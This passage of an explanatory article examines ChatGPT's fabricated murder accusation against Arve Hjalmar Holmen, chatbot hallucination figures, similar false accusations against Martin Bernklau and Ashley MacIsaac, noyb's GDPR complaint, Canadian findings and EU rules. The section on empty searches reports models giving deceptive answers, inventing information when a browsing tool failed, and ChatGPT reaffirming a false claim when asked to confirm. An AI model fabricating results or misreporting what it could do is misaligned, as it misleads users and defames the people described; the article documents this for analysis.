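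OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the thinking version of GPT-5.2, with browsing on, got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events. None of these areas is about private people. An error rate per claim can also understate the risk to someone who reads a whole answer. AIGazine, a technology site, gives overall figures for the same model of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses with at least one major error, but does not specify whether browsing was on. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays figures from the news site Mashable, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% and a lower one with browsing.

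OpenAI's 2026 figures mostly compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.3 Instant made 26.8% fewer errors than earlier models on medical, legal and financial questions when it used the web, and 19.7% fewer when it did not. On conversations in which users had reported a factual error, the reductions were 22.5% with the web and 9.6% without. A 22.5% reduction would lower an error rate of 10% to 7.75%, but OpenAI did not give the actual rates. The larger gains with the web suggest that the newer model got better at using what it found, but they don't show how its answers with search compare with its answers without.

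OpenAI claimed that its next update, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on such high-stakes questions, according to a news report reposted by TechYes (2026). It also claimed that the model was better at choosing when to search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the test questions as deliberately difficult, so their error rates would not represent everyday use, and the description does not separate answers with search from answers without it.

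OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a measure closer to Holmen's concern. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a false claim and checked whether a newer model repeated it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5, although it made only slightly fewer errors overall. A new model can therefore stop making a reported mistake but still make other mistakes nearly as often. Similarly, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer but wrongly told a journalist that he was a musician.

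There is less outside evidence on search. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a news article reposted by Human Progress, quotes a researcher named Asai who tested how well models cite scientific literature. Without internet access, GPT-5 invented or garbled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. Obscure papers are like private people in that the training data may mention them only a few times. But a real paper usually has a page in some database, which many private people lack.

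### When the search returns nothing

When a search finds no relevant page, the model can still write a biography from its parameters. OpenAI tested a related problem by giving models questions that required browsing, then disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, for example by making up the information it should have looked up. The rate was 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded in training for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had rates of 9.4% and 9.1% on a similar test, so progress appears to have slowed.

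These tests do not measure how often the model invents claims after a search that works but finds nothing. The rate could be higher than 9%, because empty or irrelevant results are more ambiguous than an error message, which clearly shows that something has gone wrong. The person might be obscure, the query might be bad or the name might have another spelling. The rate could also be lower if the lack of results leads the model to decline to answer.

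Other results in the same two system cards suggest that models still decline to answer too rarely. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking declined in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.2 about images that had been removed from the prompt. The model answered anyway in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% when the instructions required a fixed format, such as a single whole number.

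The format result may also apply to questions about people. A chatbot asked "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" can answer that no information is available. If an employer asks it to fill in a form with an applicant's education, jobs and criminal record, there is much less room for that answer, and the model might fill in every field. This is only a guess, since images and people are different subjects, but a tester could easily check it.

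### What journalists found in 2025

The most extensive outside study of chatbots that answer from the web concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The questions were in 14 languages.

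The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. They included missing or misleading citations and claims that the cited publisher had not made. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three chatbots each had them in less than 25%. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated information, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

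The study did not compare these answers with answers written without search, so the percentages don't show that search makes answers worse. Its questions also weren't about private people. The assessors had a stake in the subject because they worked for broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots use, and the EBU (2025) has called on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. But the assessors could compare the answers with news coverage they knew well, so the study usefully complements OpenAI's automated grading.

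The sourcing problems are the most relevant finding for someone like Holmen, because a reader may trust an accusation more if it has a link beside it, even if the linked page does not support it or is about somebody else. Checking the link would often expose the mistake, but a reader who does not know the person may not realise that the page is about someone different.

### The court reporter Martin Bernklau

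Martin Bernklau, a journalist from Tübingen in Germany, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would present the articles on his culture blog. Copilot's output falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who had exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, which cites the German broadcaster SWR. Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions belonged to defendants in cases he had reported on. Copilot also gave his address, his phone number and a route to his home, according to Futurism.

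The crimes in Copilot's answer were real, and the contact details suggest that it had information about the right man, but it misstated his role. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the only full name near the word "convicted" in a court report may be the journalist's. A model that links names to the words around them could then easily link the crime to the journalist. Heise points out that the same could happen to lawyers and judges.

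More information on the web would not necessarily have protected Bernklau. Every court report under his name was accurate and gave Copilot another chance to make the mistake. But Copilot may not have made the mistake while reading search results, because its training data may have contained the same articles. A record of the pages it fetched for this answer would help settle that.

### The musician Ashley MacIsaac

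In December 2025, a Google AI Overview falsely attributed another person's crimes to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates from web pages and displays with its search results. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary and cancelled a concert planned for 19 December.

The summary falsely claimed that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, luring someone over the internet, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), a Canadian Press report. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland.

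In *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, Townsend (2026) quotes MacIsaac's fear that he "could have been at a border and put in jail". MacIsaac later sued Google for defamation, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an incident monitor entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated".

The chatbot gave Bernklau the wrong role in cases he had written about, whereas the convictions in MacIsaac's summary belonged to someone else. The page behind that summary may have been accurate. If so, the mistake came from combining it with information about the musician, and there would be nothing on the page to correct.

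MacIsaac is also far better known than Holmen. He has won a Juno Award, one of Canada's main music prizes, and had a hit in 1995, so there were many web pages about him. These pages did not prevent the confusion, but they probably made it easier for him to prove the summary wrong. A private person with the same name would have less evidence to cite.

The concert also shows that this kind of error can harm someone before they know about it. Holmen found the false story himself, and no reader is known to have acted on it. MacIsaac learned about the summary from people who had already read and believed it.

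### People with few or no web pages

For a well-documented person, search mainly reduces invented details, such as a wrong birth year or a job they never had. It does much less for someone like Holmen, because there may be no page with the right details. The model can still invent a biography if the software doesn't search or the model ignores an empty result. With search, a chatbot can also attach a news report published that morning to the wrong person, which a model relying only on its parameters could not do.

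A search that finds nothing can still help a chatbot reject some false claims. If Holmen had committed a double murder that shocked Norway, a search for his name would very likely have found articles about it, so finding none is strong evidence against ChatGPT's story. A model that used this evidence properly would drop the accusation even without finding a page that contradicted it.

The same reasoning does not work for less spectacular claims. Most people who lose a job for stealing from the till or pay a fine for drunk driving never appear in a newspaper. If ChatGPT made such a claim about Holmen, a search would probably find nothing whether or not the claim was true. Search may therefore stop the most sensational false claims about private people more often than believable ones, which could do more damage with an employer. No published test has compared how well search stops each kind.

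A user can make a chatbot less likely to confuse people who share a name by adding a town, an employer or an approximate age. These details help the search engine find the right pages and help the model exclude pages about someone else. The person being asked about usually has no control over this, because other people write the questions.

Private people could also publish a page about themselves for the search to find. That might help distinguish them from a namesake, but they would have to give up some privacy to correct a mistake they did not make. Holmen's page would have to mention his home town and perhaps his sons, details he was alarmed to find in ChatGPT's answer.

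## The complaint against OpenAI and the demand to delete the claim

Holmen first complained to OpenAI himself and received what noyb describes as a "template-answer" that did not deal with his case. In March 2025, noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the story. The text certainly exists in Holmen's saved chat, but it is much less clear whether the model contains anything that corresponds to it, so a deletion order might change very little.

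### noyb's argument and requests

noyb relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that also applies in Norway. Under this principle, personal data must be accurate, and a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purposes it uses them for. The GDPR treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data, whether or not it is true. A made-up murder conviction therefore qualifies once ChatGPT attaches it to Holmen's full name.

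The legal argument in the complaint is only three paragraphs long. noyb argues that the output was false, that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to make it accurate, and that OpenAI therefore broke the law. This conflates a duty to be accurate with a duty to take reasonable steps towards accuracy. If accuracy is a strict duty, a single false sentence about a real person is a breach, and every chatbot breaks the law daily. If OpenAI only has to take reasonable steps, noyb needs to show what the company could have done, which the complaint does not do. Research on refusals suggests one such step, which is to train the model to decline more often when it does not recognise a name.

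noyb also left out the words about purposes, which may give OpenAI its best counter-argument. Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated ChatGPT from 2023 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told them that it uses personal information for models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. By that standard, a fluent false biography might be accurate enough. But people who type "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" want facts, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT to them as a way to get answers. A regulator could reasonably judge accuracy by that use.

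noyb made two requests and one suggestion:

- The authority should order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune its model, which means training it further on selected examples, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen.
- While the case is open, the authority should temporarily restrict OpenAI's use of his data.
- The authority should consider a fine. The GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

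The heading of the second request also mentions notifying everyone who received the output, but noyb did not ask for this in the text below it. Such a notice could have been useful because, if other users got the same story, as noyb claims, only OpenAI could find out who they were.

The demand for accurate results is also ambiguous. A model could learn where Holmen works and how many children he has, but OpenAI would then be processing more of his personal data. For a man with no public profile, the best answer is that ChatGPT has no reliable information about him, and noyb could have asked for that answer.

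### OpenAI's replies and the disclaimer

OpenAI has not published a formal defence. noyb attached the template answer to the complaint but did not release that answer. OpenAI told journalists only that search had improved ChatGPT's accuracy.

noyb therefore took OpenAI's position from the company's own terms, which warn that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". noyb reads this as an admission that OpenAI cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That goes too far, because a company can admit that its product makes mistakes and still argue that it takes reasonable steps to correct them.

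The dispute over the notice below the chat that ChatGPT can make mistakes is more serious. In noyb's statement, its lawyer Joakim Söderberg argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that all of it may be untrue. His colleague Kleanthi Sardeli added that a disclaimer does not suspend the law. A practical objection is that the notice warns the person who reads the answer, but the harm falls on Holmen, who may never learn that someone asked.

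The Canadian regulators tested the notice between November 2023 and May 2024. They found it in small grey type at the bottom of the page, under the box where users type, and concluded that many people might not see it. GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check, and GPT-4 gave them only when it searched the web. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that an academic had worked on a research project, and repeated the claim when the tester asked it to confirm.

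These findings support noyb's view that this disclaimer was too weak, but not its broader view that no disclaimer could help. Canada's federal privacy law requires personal information to be only as accurate as its purpose demands, and the regulators treated clear warnings as one way for users to judge whether it is accurate enough. A European authority could reason similarly. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) describes a British proposal to adjust the accuracy requirement to the purpose and context of each use, with an emphasis on informing users. Even under that approach, a false claim that someone was convicted of murder would probably be too inaccurate for any purpose.

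### Where the story could be stored

The saved chat is the easiest copy of the claim to delete, because ChatGPT users can delete their own chats. noyb noted in the complaint that the conversation still existed. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when users delete their account or turn off their chat history, it deletes the conversations within 30 days, except for reasons such as legal purposes. But deleting this chat before a regulator has read it would destroy the best evidence of what Holmen typed before ChatGPT answered.

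OpenAI may also have copied the chat for training, since ChatGPT feeds user data back into training by default, as noyb warned. But according to the Canadian findings, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only a subset of chats, which it separated from user accounts and stripped of certain identifiers. It keeps such chats for up to three years, so a copy made in August 2024 could last until August 2027. Since April 2024, users have been able to opt out of training without losing their chat history. noyb has not mentioned whether Holmen opted out.

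If OpenAI used the chat as training data, a later model could learn the false murder story from ChatGPT's own answer. The story would no longer identify Holmen if OpenAI had removed his name first, but the older filter did not catch every kind of personal information.

The parameters are the hardest place to search for the claim. OpenAI told the regulators that training repeatedly adjusts billions of them, and that the influence of any one text spreads across them. OpenAI has no index of which text changed which parameter. The murder story may not have come from any text, because nobody is known to have accused Holmen of anything before ChatGPT generated the story. A model that can generate a false biography of him can generate one for almost any name, and it is unlikely to store a biography for each.

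This argument is weaker if noyb did get the same story in other accounts. A story that returns whenever someone types a particular name behaves much like a stored record, even if no engineer can locate it. OpenAI could measure how often the story appears and train the model until it stops producing it. So noyb's unpublished tests matter for the remedy as well as for where the story came from.

Since 20 March 2025, many news articles have also mentioned Holmen's name next to the word "murder", nearly all to explain that the accusation was false. Later models may well train on these articles, which an order to delete the 2024 answer would not affect.

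### Blocking, fine-tuning, unlearning and retirement

OpenAI described its correction procedure to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners. A person requesting a correction must show, with links to the chats, that the information is about them and is wrong. OpenAI then checks whether ChatGPT still produces the claim and assesses the case individually. It may try to fine-tune the model. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist, and filters check both questions and answers for them.

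Holmen could meet the first condition more easily than most people because his full name is unusual and he has the chat. But the murder story had apparently stopped appearing by March 2025. If OpenAI could not reproduce it, the company might decide there was nothing left to correct.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer", stopping with an error message instead of writing it. They soon found other blocked names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again.

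The blocks stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusations against Hood and Turley. They also stopped it from discussing anyone else with those names or summarising documents containing them. A block on Holmen's name would now also prevent ChatGPT from telling people that the murder story was false.

| Method | Effect on the murder story | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the name | ChatGPT stops writing about Holmen | It also hides true information and affects namesakes |
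| Block the claim | ChatGPT can discuss him but not accuse him of murder | A different false crime can pass the filter |
| Make ChatGPT search first | Web pages can correct the model | Most private people have few useful pages |
| Fine-tune the model | The story becomes less likely | An unusual wording or another language may bring it back |
| Unlearn a text | The model loses what it learned from that text | There may be no such text |
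| Retire the model | That model no longer answers users | Its successor can invent another story |

Fine-tuning comes closest to what noyb asked for. OpenAI could train the model on many versions of Holmen's question, each paired with the answer that it has no information about him. This is feasible for one man, but OpenAI can't do it for every private person. OpenAI would do better to train the model to decline questions about any unfamiliar name, which would protect Holmen without adding his name to another training set.

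Unlearning methods change a model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a certain text. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this is not currently feasible for its models. Researchers have had partial success in experiments, but in some cases the removed material came back, for example after they compressed the model. The text to unlearn for the details about the town and the children could be an old web page, if one exists, but OpenAI would first have to find a text behind the murder claim.

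noyb's press statement suggests that only retraining the entire model could give Holmen certainty. Even that would not be enough if the story was an invention, because a new model that had never encountered his name could still respond to it with a crime. Retraining would remove only what the old model had learned about his family.

Retiring a model has the same limit. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and Canada's federal commissioner counted this in the company's favour. Retirement does stop a model from repeating a story to users, which an order to delete a single sentence could not guarantee.

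### Does a model contain personal data?

According to noyb, OpenAI would still break the law if it only hid the false story, because the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data it shares. This argument assumes that the model contains the story in some form.

According to Christakis's summary, the data protection authority in Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data. The authority reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical relationships, which lose the link to specific people, and that the model then creates each answer instead of looking it up. Researchers can sometimes extract training text from a model, but the authority discounted this because it considered extraction too difficult for ordinary users.

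Critics replied that if a model outputs personal data, the model must contain it. They pointed to facts that appear all over the internet, such as Donald Trump's date of birth, which a model reproduces reliably. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it applies much better to such facts than to the false claim that Holmen murdered his two sons.

On 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a position between the two in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract data about individuals in its training data, or to obtain such data by asking it questions. Authorities have to assess each model separately. If a company trained a model unlawfully, they can impose measures up to ordering the company to delete it.

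The opinion makes the Hamburg authority's general rule hard to defend, but it only partly helps noyb. Its test concerns data about people in the training data. If the training data included a page about Holmen's family and ChatGPT took the details about the town and the sons from it, the model may well contain personal data about him. An invented murder was not in the training data, so the opinion does not settle whether the model contains that. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) requested the opinion and did not ask about accuracy.

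Both sides agree that the GDPR covers the answer Holmen received. The Hamburg authority explicitly let people demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot writes about them. The two sides disagree about whether a filter is enough. Under Hamburg's approach, OpenAI could comply by making sure ChatGPT never shows the story. noyb would also want to know what the model writes when the filter is off. That is a sensible request, because filters fail and OpenAI also sells its models to other companies.

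### From Norway to Ireland

noyb named the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the respondent and left out OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop-shop". When a company has its main establishment in one country of the European Economic Area, the authority there leads on complaints from all the others. For OpenAI, that would be the DPC, which noyb accused in the complaint of offering companies "protection by inaction".

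To keep the case in Norway, noyb argued that OpenAI makes its decisions about ChatGPT in San Francisco. The Irish subsidiary opened in September 2023 in a shared office building in Dublin. noyb found 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support. It added that the Italian authority had opened an investigation into OpenAI's video generator Sora in March 2024 without using the one-stop-shop. noyb also argued that even if the Irish company did share in the decisions, Holmen could still choose to complain about the American one alone.

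A LinkedIn search is weak evidence of who controls a language model, but the legal point was reasonable. In February 2024, the European Data Protection Board had said that a European head office counts as the main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data. But OpenAI had made its Irish company the official provider of ChatGPT in the region that same month, half a year before Holmen asked his question.

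The attempt to keep the case in Norway failed. According to noyb's case log, Datatilsynet confirmed receipt of the complaint on the day of filing and sent updates on 22 April and 9 May 2025. The next entry, on 30 June, is an update from the DPC, "which is now lead supervisory authority". noyb has not published the updates or a reason for the transfer. The log still lists the American company as responsible for the data.

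Datatilsynet stays involved because it received the complaint. The DPC must show it a draft decision, and Datatilsynet can object. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. If the DPC finds no breach and the other authorities accept this, Datatilsynet issues the rejection, so that Holmen can challenge it in a Norwegian court.

More than eighteen months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. It has not reported any order, fine or draft decision, or any sign that an authority granted the temporary restriction. The restriction would matter only while the case was open, so the delay has already made the request much less useful.

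### The earlier complaint about a date of birth

noyb had already filed a complaint about a ChatGPT fabrication in April 2024, with the Austrian authority. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, reports that this was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop the error. According to Christakis, who quotes noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could do so only by blocking all information about him. Because he was a public figure, this would interfere with the company's freedom to inform and the public's right to know.

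The freedom-of-information argument is much weaker in Holmen's case. The public has no obvious interest in what ChatGPT can write about a museum worker, and before the complaint, blocking his name would have deprived readers of almost nothing. OpenAI's technical argument has also weakened. By 2026, the company had told the Canadian regulators that it could block individual details about a public figure and still let ChatGPT discuss the rest.

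The 2024 complaint also accused OpenAI of failing to tell Schrems which data it held about him and where they came from. noyb criticised OpenAI's handling of such access requests again in its 2025 press statement, but left this out of Holmen's complaint. That seems a missed opportunity, because a proper answer to an access request might have shown whether the training data contained anything about Holmen's family.

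The wrong birthday did far less harm than the murder story but is easier to deal with legally. Schrems could prove his real birthday with a passport, whereas Holmen had to show that something never happened. The earlier complaint also ended up in Ireland, where the DPC received it from Austria in September 2024 and was still working on it in March 2025, according to TechCrunch. The Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had also filed a complaint about OpenAI in Poland in 2023.

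### What Canada's regulators found

The Canadian investigation is the most detailed official account of how OpenAI handles false statements about people. It examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not later models, so it does not directly cover ChatGPT's answer about Holmen. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) shows that the four regulators applied different laws and reached different conclusions.

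| Regulator | Accuracy | Outcome of the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada (federal) | Breach | Conditionally resolved |
| Alberta | Breach | Unresolved, because of consent |
| British Columbia | Breach in certain uses | Unresolved, because of consent |
| Quebec | No finding | Consent and retention unresolved; purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved |

In British Columbia, the duty to keep personal information accurate applies only if someone is likely to use the information to make a decision about the person, or if the company is likely to pass it to another organisation. Quebec's law also ties accuracy to decisions, and its regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had made any such decisions.

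The regulators' main criticism on accuracy was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without checking how often it was right about people. When they asked for such figures, OpenAI referred them to an outside study in which ChatGPT had a 3% error rate at summarising documents, a different task. OpenAI later published results from PersonQA, a test with questions about people. Without web access, OpenAI's models answered between 15.5% and 70% of the questions correctly, averaging 41%.

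OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT was unlikely to disclose much about private individuals because they rarely appear in its training data. But models also invent more about subjects that rarely appear there, as the answer about Holmen illustrates. The regulators found several false statements about private people.

They accepted that OpenAI may be unable to guarantee that a false claim will never return, but criticised gaps in its correction procedure, above all that OpenAI does nothing when it can't verify that the information concerns the person who complained. OpenAI then described a newer method in which, after a correction request, it can nudge ChatGPT to search the web whenever someone asks about that person. The federal commissioner accepted this, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate way to correct errors.

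That conclusion seems generous, because most private people have no web page that could correct an invented story. Holmen has had such pages only since the news coverage. The commissioner also relied largely on OpenAI's own description of its measures, though the company must send quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has kept its promises.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists further steps that OpenAI agreed to take, although it disagreed with most of the findings. OpenAI would explain its privacy practices and training sources more clearly. Within three months, it would warn people without an account, before their first question, that it may use their chats for training. Within six months, it would make its data exports easier to read, confirm safeguards for retired datasets, and test a rule that ChatGPT must not reveal the names or birth dates of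 public figures' underage relatives. That rule would not cover Holmen's sons, because their father is not a public figure. OpenAI did not promise any specific level of accuracy about private people.

OpenAI told the regulators that it will reveal whether a person's name appears in its training data, even if it cannot link data to the person who asks. This could help Holmen directly. If "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" does not appear, it is much less likely that OpenAI stored a page about his family. A match would be less informative, since it could come from a race result, but it would give the DPC a reason to ask for the page.

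### ChatGPT as a search engine under EU law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. noyb had called ChatGPT "officially a search engine" in its press statement 17 months earlier, but that description referred to ChatGPT's new search function and had no legal effect.

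The strictest DSA rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. According to what appears to be the Commission's announcement, reposted by the transatlantic business group EACCNY, ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines.

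Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that from January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year, including risks to fundamental rights. These rights include privacy and data protection, so the assessment should cover false accusations against private people. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it finds and pay for independent audits. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that the Commission and Ireland's media regulator can demand data to check compliance.

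It is unclear how far this covers an answer like the one Holmen received, which ChatGPT probably wrote without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but they leave the question open. If the Commission decides that it does not count, the new duties may not cover answers that a model writes without a web page to rely on.

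The designation also gives Holmen no new right to have a claim deleted. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) lists the removal of illegal content among OpenAI's obligations. But the DSA's formal system for reporting illegal content applies to hosting services. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), written before the designation, notes that the law does not classify search engines as hosting services or as either of the other two types of intermediary service. The GDPR still applies alongside the DSA, and Holmen's complaint stays with the DPC.

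The most useful change may be that the DSA lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study such risks. They could ask how often ChatGPT accuses private people of crimes, with and without search, which nobody outside the company has been able to calculate. The risk assessments alone are less likely to provide this figure, because OpenAI writes them itself.

### Defamation law

Holmen could in theory have sued for defamation, but no report suggests that he did. One problem was that ChatGPT had shown the text only to him. JD Harriman, the lawyer whom Smith interviewed, expected further difficulties in the United States with proving negligence and actual harm, and doubted that a court would expect people to take a chatbot's statement as fact. A court in Georgia accepted a similar argument in May 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely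 accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and to the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Norwegian courts would apply their own rules. A GDPR complaint avoids most of these obstacles because Holmen does not have to prove that anyone else read the story or that he lost money, but it can't win him damages.
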